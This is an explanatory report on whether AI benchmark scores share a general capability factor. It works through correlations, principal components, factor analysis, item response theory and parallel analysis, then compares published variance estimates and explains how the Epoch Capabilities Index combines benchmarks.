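# Evidence for a general capability factor across AI benchmarks

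## What would it mean for AI models to have one general capability?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Developers and outside testers test language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) on dozens of benchmarks, which cover tasks such as school arithmetic, graduate science and repairing real software. Models that score higher than others on one benchmark tend to score higher on the rest, so a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming and general knowledge too. Researchers who analyse large tables of scores often find that a single dimension accounts for most of the differences between models. They call that dimension a general factor, a term from the study of human intelligence, where psychologists have argued over its meaning for more than a century.

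In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. "General capability" in this statistical sense is narrower than the versatility the phrase suggests. A group of weak models can show a strong general factor if the stronger ones among them do better on every test. A single model cannot show one, because a correlation requires several test-takers who differ from one another.

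### From a table of scores to a positive manifold

The analysis starts with a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Krakauer's matrix covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of its cells are empty. Early models have no scores on benchmarks that appeared years later, and testers seldom run the old, easy benchmarks on new models. As a result, only 19 of the 39 models have results on all five of the benchmarks central to his analysis.

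A correlation summarizes two columns of the table in one number, using only the models with scores on both benchmarks. The calculation converts each score to its distance from that benchmark's average, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of the benchmark's scores). It then multiplies each model's two distances together and averages the products. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the pairs of scores fall exactly on an upward-sloping line, close to 0 when a good score on one benchmark is little help in predicting the other, and negative when models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in one benchmark's scores that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to 49%.

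A set of tests shows a positive manifold when every pair of tests in it correlates positively. Krakauer's formal definition also requires that at least five models have scores on both tests in each pair. Even a very weak positive correlation meets the condition, such as the 0.04 in his data between HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge.

### The pattern in people

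The British psychologist Charles Spearman found the pattern long before there were computers to test. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared pupils' standing in four school subjects with their musical talent and with their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. He obtained these correlations:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
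|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and they average 0.61. Musical talent correlates more strongly with Classics than with pitch discrimination, which surprised people who thought of music as a separate gift. Every other measure correlates most strongly with Classics, and the remaining measures correlate next most strongly with French. A single quantity behind all the scores would produce this order, because the correlation between two tests would be the product of each test's correlation with that quantity. Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw, in different degrees, on a common "fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".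 His parenthesis left open whether the common element was one thing or several, and researchers who study AI models now face the same question.

He also saw that some tests share more than the common element. He compared two Latin exercises with two French ones and calculated that what the Latin pair had in common overlapped by only 74% with what the French pair had in common. The other 26% was specific to each language. Psychologists would now call that a group factor, a smaller dimension that only some of the tests share.

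Later work made the positive manifold one of the most dependable findings in psychology. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between human cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor's share of the variance at 40 to 50%. The psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century, including some by researchers who had reported no general factor. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021), he found a general component in every one, and it usually accounted for around 40% of people's differences in performance. The pattern also appears outside Western samples. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that all 55 correlations among 11 tests were positive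 in a sample of 217 Ecuadorian adults. Correlations among individual IQ test items are less consistent, and according to *g versus c*, tables of them often contain some zero and negative entries.

The cause of the pattern in people is still unknown. Deary and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which a person's score on a vocabulary test depends partly on general ability, a talent for verbal tests, skill at that particular test, and whether they were having a good day.

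Measurement errors, such as those caused by a person's good days, lower the correlations between tests. Spearman devised a correction for this and tested it at a rifle range, where a man and a woman shot repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's sets of hits correlated with one another at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives about 1.00, which is the correct result because both had aimed at the same bands. A benchmark with thousands of questions has far less measurement error than a short test given to a tired child, and Ilić and Gignac list reliable scores among the reasons why AI models may show higher correlations than people do. Comparing the raw correlations alone therefore cannot show that models have the more general ability.

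### Principal components, with a worked example

Principal component analysis summarises a table of correlations in a few numbers. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes it as creating new, uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. The first component is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that spreads the models out as far as possible, with the squared weights adding up to 1. The second spreads them out as far as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks. The analysis takes the correlation matrix as input and produces a set of weights for each component, a component score for each model, and an eigenvalue for each component, which is the amount of variance it captures. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so with K benchmarks the eigenvalues add up to K,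 and a component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by K.

Suppose that K benchmarks all correlate with one another at the same value r. Each row of the correlation matrix then holds a single 1 and K − 1 copies of r. No benchmark differs from any other, so the first component weights them all equally, and its eigenvalue is simply the total of a row:

λ₁ = 1 + (K − 1)r, and its share of the variance = λ₁ / K

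With four benchmarks and r = 0.7, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1, so the first component's share of the variance is 3.1 / 4 = 77.5%. The other three components each have an eigenvalue of 1 − r = 0.3 and a share of 7.5%. Each represents a contrast, such as doing better on one benchmark than on another.

The first component's share can also be written as r + (1 − r)/K, so it is close to the average correlation when there are many benchmarks and higher when there are few. It can never fall below 1/K, so with four benchmarks it is 25% even if they are completely uncorrelated. In real data, correlations differ from pair to pair, and using their average as r gives a lower limit on the share. For Spearman's six measures, that limit is about 68%.

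A benchmark's loading is its weight on a component, and authors report loadings on two scales. Krakauer gives the weights themselves, which are between 0.44 and 0.46 on the first component for his five central benchmarks. Five exactly equal weights would each be 0.447, so these loadings are less modest than they look. Other authors multiply each weight by the square root of the component's eigenvalue, which converts it into the correlation between the benchmark and the component. Krakauer's first eigenvalue is 4.50, so his loadings would be roughly 0.95 on that scale.

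### Factor analysis and the variance that tests share

Principal component analysis summarises all the variance in the table, including whatever is peculiar to one benchmark. Factor analysis tries to separate the two. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the basic model as

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of one model's scores, f its standing on a small number of hidden factors, L the table of loadings, and e the part of each score that the factors do not explain. An unusual answer format that trips up some models would belong in e. Principal component analysis, Kearns observes, amounts to setting e to zero. The difference shows in the calculation. As Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper (2021) explain in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, component analysis works on the full correlation matrix, with 1s down the diagonal. Factor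 analysis first replaces each 1 with the test's communality, meaning the part of its variance that the common factors account for.

In the worked example, each pair of the four benchmarks correlates at 0.7. If one factor explains every correlation, each 0.7 is the product of two equal loadings, so each loading is the square root of 0.7, or about 0.84. The factor then accounts for 70% of each benchmark's variance, and the remaining 30% is specific to that benchmark. Component analysis of the same numbers gave 77.5%, because the first component also includes some benchmark-specific variance. The difference shrinks with more benchmarks, and *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* reports that the two methods often produce similar results in practice.

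A factor's share of the variance is the sum of its squared loadings divided by the number of tests. The squares of the published loadings on Ilić and Gignac's general factor for language models sum to 7.87 across 12 tests, so the factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance.

Factor analysis can be exploratory or confirmatory. In an exploratory analysis, researchers let the data determine every loading. In a confirmatory analysis, they decide beforehand which tests belong to which factor, fix the other loadings at zero, and check whether the resulting model fits the data. Confirmatory analysis is the stricter test of a theory about abilities because the model may not fit.

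Neither kind can establish that a factor exists inside the test-takers. The hidden factor appears as a cause in the equation because the analyst assumed it was one. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* distinguishes a factor that causes test performance from one that merely results from it, as a price index results from prices. Krakauer makes the same distinction between psychometric g, a statistical regularity, and psychological g, a single capacity that would explain the regularity. If developers train many separate abilities at the same time, those abilities could produce the same loadings as one underlying ability.

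### Item response theory

Correlations and loadings describe straight-line relationships, and benchmark scores do not follow straight lines. A percentage cannot pass 100, and a model that guesses on a five-option test will still get about 20. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, builds both limits in. Its input is the record of which test-taker got which question right. Its output is an ability estimate for every test-taker and a difficulty estimate for every question, on one common scale. The version that Kearns uses gives the probability of a correct answer as

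p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−α(θ − β)])

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The guessing rate c is the chance that a very weak model answers correctly. The discrimination α determines how steeply the curve rises, and so how well the question separates models just below its difficulty from those just above it. For example, if a question has five options (c = 0.2), a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, a model with ability 0 has a 60% chance of answering correctly. A model two units stronger has about a 90% chance, and a model two units weaker has about a 30% chance. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a benchmark that is much too easy or much too hard gives little information about the models tested.

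Kearns extends the formula from single questions to whole tests by assuming that all the questions within a test are equally difficult. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model from the research group Epoch AI, applies the same idea to dozens of benchmarks. The method works well even when some scores are missing. A model given only hard tests and a model given only easy ones can be placed on the same scale, provided that enough other models link the two sets of tests. But the usual version assumes a single ability, so a clear ranking from it is no evidence that only one ability exists.

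### Parallel analysis

Researchers have to decide how many components or factors to keep. A popular rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a component should explain at least as much as a single test. Cosemans and colleagues explain that this rule tends to keep too many because chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1 in any finite sample.

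Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold with thresholds computed from random data. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers, each with as many rows and columns as the real one, and computes the eigenvalues of every table. The real first eigenvalue must exceed either the average or the 95th percentile of the random first eigenvalues. The analyst then tests the second eigenvalue in the same way, and so on, stopping at the first failure. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity, the table has 83 models and six creative domains. Its first eigenvalue is 4.89, well above the 95th percentile of 1.53 across 1,000 random tables.

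Parallel analysis often finds only one dimension in AI benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports this result for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The result is good evidence that a first dimension exists but poor evidence against a second. Eigenvalues must add up to the number of tests, so a large first eigenvalue leaves little for the rest. In *AGC-Bench*, the other five total 1.11, so the second could hardly exceed the eigenvalues of random tables, which lie around 1. Cosemans and colleagues describe a similar criticism from statisticians, who hold that random tables are the right comparison only for the first eigenvalue. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parallel analysis pointed to one dimension, but a one-factor model fitted badly. They reached an acceptable fit only after adding a smaller factor for knowledge and reading and a few links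 between closely related tests.

### Leading everywhere, being good at everything, improving everywhere

Discussions of general capability in AI often conflate three questions: whether models that do better than others on one test also do better on other tests, whether one model is equally good at everything by human standards, and whether all abilities improve at the same speed. A general factor is evidence only about the first, because it is based on correlations between benchmarks. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each benchmark's average score and dividing by its spread, which removes the information needed to answer the other two questions.

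Scores on two tests can correlate perfectly even if every model does well on one and badly on the other. For example, if three models score 90, 92 and 94 on a law exam and 5, 10 and 15 on a test of reading clock faces, the correlation is 1. Real data show a milder version of this. The models in Ilić and Gignac's sample averaged 18% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 74% on Winogrande, which asks for the missing word in a sentence. Scores on the two tests still correlate at 0.69, and every other pair among the twelve tests also correlates positively. The gap between the averages doesn't measure unevenness by human standards, since Winogrande offers two options per question and guessing would get about half of them right. Judging how uneven a model is, which people in the field call jaggedness, requires human scores on the same questions, and a score matrix of models contains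 none.

A high correlation between abilities also doesn't show how fast each one improves. Krakauer fitted a line to each benchmark's scores by model release date and found that they rose by about 9 percentage points a year on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by about 34 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. His first component still explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks that included both. The correlation between two abilities can be close to 1 even if one advances almost four times as fast as the other, as long as the same models are ahead in each.

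## How much of the variation in benchmark scores does one factor explain?

Published estimates of how much of the variance in AI benchmark scores the first dimension explains range from about 50% to 90%. The estimates use different models, tests and calculations, and these choices alone can change the figure by tens of percentage points.

### Early estimates from open models

The best-known figure, 85%, comes from *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023). Ilić analysed the scores of all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. The analysis started with 60 subtests, 57 of them the subject sections of MMLU. To exclude subtests that were too hard, Ilić kept only those on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more, since guessing alone would give about 25%. The published loadings cover 23 subtests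 (the text says 22), 20 of them from MMLU. Correlations between subtests averaged 0.84. A second factor would have raised the variance explained only from 85% to 87%. Parallel analysis supported keeping it, but three other criteria did not, and the two factors correlated at 0.8, so Ilić kept one.

To test whether the factor depended on the choice of tests, Ilić drew 20 subtests at random, split them into two sets of ten, computed a general factor from each set, and repeated this 100 times. The models' standings on the two factors correlated at 0.99 on average. A high correlation is unsurprising, because almost all the subtests came from MMLU, so each pair of sets was close to two halves of the same exam. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, was one of the few subtests from outside MMLU. Its loading was 0.57, so the general factor accounted for only 32% of its variance.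 A second dataset, with 88 models' scores on the ten language tests of the GLUE leaderboard, is better evidence that the result generalises. The first factor again accounted for 85% of the variance.

Ilić and Gignac then used a broader set of 12 tests and a stricter sample. Many leaderboard entries are slight variants of one another, so they kept only 591 of 3,862 models. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor explained 66% of the variance. Omega hierarchical, the share of the variance in the *total* score that comes from the general factor, was 0.94, compared with the mid to high 0.80s for human test batteries. It can be far higher than the factor's share in the average test, because the parts peculiar to each test partly cancel out when the scores are added up. A high omega therefore means that the total measures the general factor well, even if single tests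 do not.

Larger models scored higher on the factor. The number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) accounted for about a quarter of the variance in factor scores, and the gains were steepest below about 10 billion parameters.

Ilić and Gignac named the factor "artificial general ability". They avoided "artificial general intelligence" partly because none of their tests covered spatial ability. They also left open whether the factor was "merely artificial general achievement". Gignac had argued elsewhere, with Eva Szodorai, that the evidence for achievement was stronger. An intelligence test is supposed to pose unfamiliar problems, but a language model may have been trained on many similar ones, so a high score may be more like a good exam result after long study. The correlations can't be used to tell intelligence from achievement, since either would produce a strong general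 factor.

The leaderboard may also not be well suited to this kind of analysis. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) concludes that the leaderboard seems to rank models on a single characteristic. But attempts to improve a factor model's fit to the first version, which Ilić used, often failed to converge. The second version, which has harder tests, gave an interpretable structure.

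### Using the components to predict other results

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) asked whether the principal components of benchmark scores predict results on other tasks or only summarise the tests already run. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models, which are models before the further training that turns them into assistants. The models came from 21 families, each a set of related models of different sizes. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming.

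Their method has two parts. Within a family, each model's position on the components rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. Families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into capability. Across families, one formula links the components to accuracy on a new task:

accuracy ≈ h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's positions on the three components, and the β weights and α are specific to the task. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and h sets the highest accuracy the curve can reach. Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to weaker models and used it to predict the results of stronger ones. In the standard set-up they fitted it to 47 models and tested it on 30.

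They tried this on three kinds of result:

- **"Emergent" tasks.** Earlier researchers had reported that ability on some tasks appears abruptly once models reach a certain size. Ruan and colleagues took four of these, including unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers, and found smooth curves that the weaker models were enough to predict. Training compute alone predicted the results much less well. They had published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions also held for newer models that they checked that September, including Llama 3.1 405B.
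- **Agent tasks.** Scores on simple benchmarks predicted how well GPT-4 would do on two collections of tasks that require many successive actions. This was a small test, with two held-out models on one collection and one on the other.
- **Prompting methods.** They predicted how much stronger models would gain on school mathematics from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

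These successes are evidence that a few dimensions explain benchmark scores, which is a weaker claim than that one dimension does. Ruan and colleagues used three components because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments, even though the second and third together explain only about 17% of the variance. Their forecasts of agent performance also put a lot of weight on programming. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue that the earlier method fits poorly because it needs a separate coefficient for every pairing of model family and benchmark. In their analysis of 12 leaderboard benchmarks, separate patterns for each skill described the effect of scale better than one overall law did.

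### Results for recent models

Most of the models in these early studies were small by today's standards, and most of the tests were multiple-choice. Two studies from 2026 use newer models and harder tasks. The two studies are not fully independent of each other, because both take their scores from Artificial Analysis. This firm runs the tests itself under uniform conditions.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, including competition mathematics, programming and command-line tasks. One factor accounted for 75% of the total variance. Loadings ranged from 0.768 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, to 0.943 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions. Squaring these loadings shows that the factor accounts for 89% of the variance on GPQA Diamond and 59% on Humanity's Last Exam, which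 leaves about two-fifths of the variance on the latter outside the general factor.

In *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the first principal component explained 79% of the variance in scores on 12 benchmarks. The analysis used the 96 configurations, out of 421, that had scores on all 12, where a configuration is one model at one reasoning-effort setting. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks for software agents, and these correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another. Parallel analysis kept a single factor.

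Zhu also hid each work-related benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. With the linear methods that predicted best, the average squared error was 0.037 lower with three factors than with one (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the benchmark's whole variance is 1. This improvement disappeared and reversed with methods based on decision trees. Any useful information beyond the first factor was therefore modest in this test, though the standard rule for counting factors had not detected it.

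Epoch AI reports correlations between benchmarks, not the share of variation that one factor explains. Scores flatten out as a benchmark becomes too easy, so Epoch uses rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and ignore the distances between their scores. The median correlation across all pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. Epoch's staff sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. On its main page, Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17.

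### A dominant factor can coexist with clusters

The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 looks small, and it is tempting to conclude that categories such as coding and maths hardly matter. A small example shows why that would be a mistake. Suppose there are two coding tests and two maths tests, and Epoch's medians hold exactly:

| | Coding A | Coding B | Maths A | Maths B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding A | 1 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
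| Coding B | 0.79 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Maths A | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Maths B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 3.15, so the first component weights all four tests equally and has an eigenvalue of 3.15. It explains 3.15 / 4, or about 79%, of the variance. The second component contrasts coding with maths. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.79 − 0.68 − 0.68 = 0.43, so it explains about 11%. The remaining two components contrast the tests within each pair. Each has an eigenvalue of 0.21 and explains about 5%.

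The table has two clusters by design, but the Kaiser criterion and parallel analysis would normally both miss them, because the second eigenvalue, 0.43, is well below 1. With n coding tests and n maths tests, that eigenvalue is 0.21 + 0.11n, so it exceeds 1 only when n is at least 8. Few studies have that many tests in one field.

The clusters matter when choosing a model for a particular kind of work. In this example, models' average scores on the coding tests correlate at 0.76 with their averages on the maths tests, so a linear prediction of maths from coding would account for 58% of the variance in the maths averages. Someone who needs a model for mathematical work would learn a good deal from its coding scores but would still want to see its maths scores.

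The same table can also produce several different "shares". One simple factor model has a general factor that accounts for 68% of each test's variance, a coding or maths factor that accounts for another 11%, and a remainder of 21% that is specific to the test. This reproduces all the correlations exactly, and gives:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First component's share of total variance | 3.15 / 4 | 79% |
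| General factor's share of total variance | 0.68 / 1 | 68% |
| General factor's share of common variance | 0.68 / 0.79 | 86% |
| Omega hierarchical | 10.88 / 12.6 | 0.86 |

Common variance leaves out the 21% of variance that is specific to each test. For omega, 12.6 is the variance of the sum of the four scores, and 10.88 is the part that comes from the general factor.

### Why the estimates differ so much

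The main studies differ in almost every respect that affects the result:

| Study | Models | Tests | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | 23 | Factor, total variance | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, total variance | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Component, total variance | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor, total variance | 75% |
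| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Component, total variance | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Component, total variance | 90% |

Some of the differences between estimates come from the calculation alone. The average correlation of 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data implies that a first principal component would explain at least 75% of the variance, nine points more than their general factor. Zhu also reports, for the same 96 configurations, that the first of three extracted factors has 74.5% of the common variance. If the analysis extracted only one factor, that share would be 100% by definition. Researchers can also rotate several factors, redistributing the shared variance among them to make each easier to interpret. Rotation can split a strong general dimension into several moderate ones. For example, Ruan and colleagues cite an analysis of 29 models in which three factors together explain 82% of the variation,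 but we can't tell from that total how large a single general factor would have been.

Using fewer tests raises the first component's share of the variance, but usually not by much. If the first component explained 90% of the variance in five equally correlated benchmarks, it would explain 88.5% in twelve benchmarks with the same correlations.

The similarity of the tests has a larger effect. With Epoch's median correlations, the first component would explain 84% of the variance for four tests from one category and 76% for four from different categories. Ilić's 85% comes mostly from sections of one exam, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that similar tests may have inflated their own figure. Less familiar kinds of test can correlate much more weakly with the rest. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, visual pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with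 the average of standard benchmarks. That result comes from at most ten models, so it isn't a reliable estimate, but it is a reason to include more such tests.

**Spread of models.** Correlations are higher when the sample includes both very weak and very strong models. Suppose general ability accounts for 80% of the variance on each of 12 benchmarks, and the other 20% is specific to each benchmark. The correlations between benchmarks are then 0.8, and the first component explains 82% of the total variance. In a narrower sample of models, where the standard deviation of general ability is half as large, its variance falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while the specific variance stays at 0.2. The correlations drop to 0.5, and the first component explains 54%. Statisticians call this effect of sampling a narrower range "range restriction".

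In an example from Epoch AI, METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has results for models released from 2019 to 2025, while Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. Almost any benchmark will rank models released several years apart in the same order, which is one way release dates can strengthen a general factor.

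Researchers handle missing scores in different ways, each with a drawback. Zhu kept only the configurations with a score on every benchmark, and so dropped more than three-quarters of the total. The remaining 96 may not be typical, because they are the ones testers had run on the newer work-related benchmarks. Epoch AI compared each pair of benchmarks using the models scored on both, with a minimum of five. With only five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time by chance.

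Missing scores can also be estimated. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) compiled a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks with only 23.3% of the cells filled. They hid some known scores and found that a method based on two dimensions recovered them best, with a median error of 4.6 points. In the largest blocks with no missing scores, two factors explained over 90% of the variance. Calculating this share from the completed table would have been partly circular, because two-dimensional estimates make a table look two-dimensional. The researchers had also merged near-duplicate models and benchmarks, because duplicates would have made the scores look more predictable than they were.

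**Measurement error.** Longer tests give more reliable scores and therefore higher correlations with each other. The median test in Ilić and Gignac's set had 300 questions. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.73 for the full set.

Figures can also be misattributed. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute 85% to the study of 591 models and 12 benchmarks, which found 66%. The 85% comes from Ilić's earlier analysis, which used different models and relied heavily on MMLU.

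## How are dozens of benchmarks turned into one capability score?

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long. GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much more capable. Strong models also become hard to tell apart when their scores cluster near 100%. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that a benchmark takes one to three years to reach that point.

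Tracking progress over a longer period requires combining several benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying method. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and some of its safety researchers co-wrote it.

### Capability, difficulty and slope

The method predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

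score = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the item response formula without the guessing rate and with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks because many developers and testers never publish results for individual questions. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark in half and entering the halves separately would double its weight without adding information.

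Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 per point. A model with a capability of 140 is ten points short, so x = 0.1 × (−10) = −1 and its predicted score is 27%. The predicted score is 50% for a model at 150, 73% at 160, 88% at 170 and 95% at 180. Above 150, each ten-point step in capability adds less to the score than the one before.

Two benchmarks can be equally difficult and still have very different slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming on unusual problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML separates models over a wider range of capability.

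Suppose the benchmark in the first example is a coding test, and a maths test has the same difficulty and slope. A model scores 73% on coding and 50% on maths. The coding result alone would give it a capability score of 160, and the maths result alone would give it 150. The single capability score with the smallest squared errors is about 155, at which the formula predicts about 62% on both tests. That is 11 percentage points too low for coding and 12 too high for maths. Another model that scored 62% on both tests would also get about 155, so a buyer who saw only the index could not tell the two models apart.

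The difficulty parameter accounts for gaps between a model's raw scores on easy and hard tests. GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, but 19% on FrontierMath, which is much harder.

### Comparing models that share no test

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They therefore used models with results on several benchmarks to link the rest of the data.

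For example, suppose an old benchmark and a new one each have a slope of 0.1. Model A has a score only on the old benchmark, 73%, which puts it 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the old benchmark and 12% on the new one, which puts it 20 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 20 points below the new one's. The new benchmark is therefore 40 points harder than the old one. Model C has a score only on the new benchmark, 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which is 30 points above Model A.

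In practice the slopes are also unknown and every score is somewhat noisy, so one linking model is not nearly enough. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

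The links are weakest at the top of the scale. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores on them fall on the flat lower end of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this makes their method somewhat overestimate how difficult these benchmarks are.

The benchmark scores also don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference C − D matters. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes changes no prediction either. Two values therefore have to be chosen, just as Celsius needs two fixed points. Ho and colleagues gave the Winogrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 150 is therefore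 meaningful only relative to other models and benchmarks, and the scale has no maximum.

### The Bayesian version of November 2026

In November 2026 Epoch changed its method of fitting the formula, but not the formula itself. Álvarez and Barry (2026) explain in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch wanted better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models. Where the original method produced a single best value for each parameter, the Bayesian method produces a range of plausible values with a probability for each. A model's published ECI is the mean of its distribution, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Because the method estimates all the models together, an analyst can calculate the probability that one is stronger than another instead of judging from overlapping error bars. The two anchor models have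 no interval because their values are fixed by definition.

The new version also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark and models the noise as smaller close to 0 and 100%. Scores near the top are still poor evidence of capability, because the curve flattens faster than the noise shrinks. With a slope of 0.1, one extra point of capability adds 2.5 percentage points to a score of 50%, but less than half a percentage point to a score of 95%. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index, in which a score of 50% on the hardest private FrontierMath problems gives a capability estimate of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% gives an estimate of 176, give or take 4. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

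The new version describes scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch replaces those scores with 0.1% and 99.9%. Within two weeks, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. The objection is plausible because, on a curve with a slope of 0.1, a predicted score of 99% requires a capability 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% requires 69. A model's other scores pull its estimate back down, but the strongest models have the most perfect scores and the fewest hard tests to correct for them.

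### How well one number predicts the scores

Ho and colleagues tested the original method with cross-validation, repeatedly hiding a tenth of the scores and predicting them from the rest. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variance in the hidden scores (R² = 0.86), and the typical error was about 10 percentage points.

The 86% overstates the role of general capability because it pools all the benchmarks. Part of it comes from predicting that models will score higher on easy benchmarks than on hard ones, which would be possible even if all the models were equally capable. Comparing predicted with actual scores within each benchmark removes this effect. The average R² was then 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures are still high for a method that gives each model one number, but they leave an average of 19% to 29% of the variation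 between models on a benchmark unexplained.

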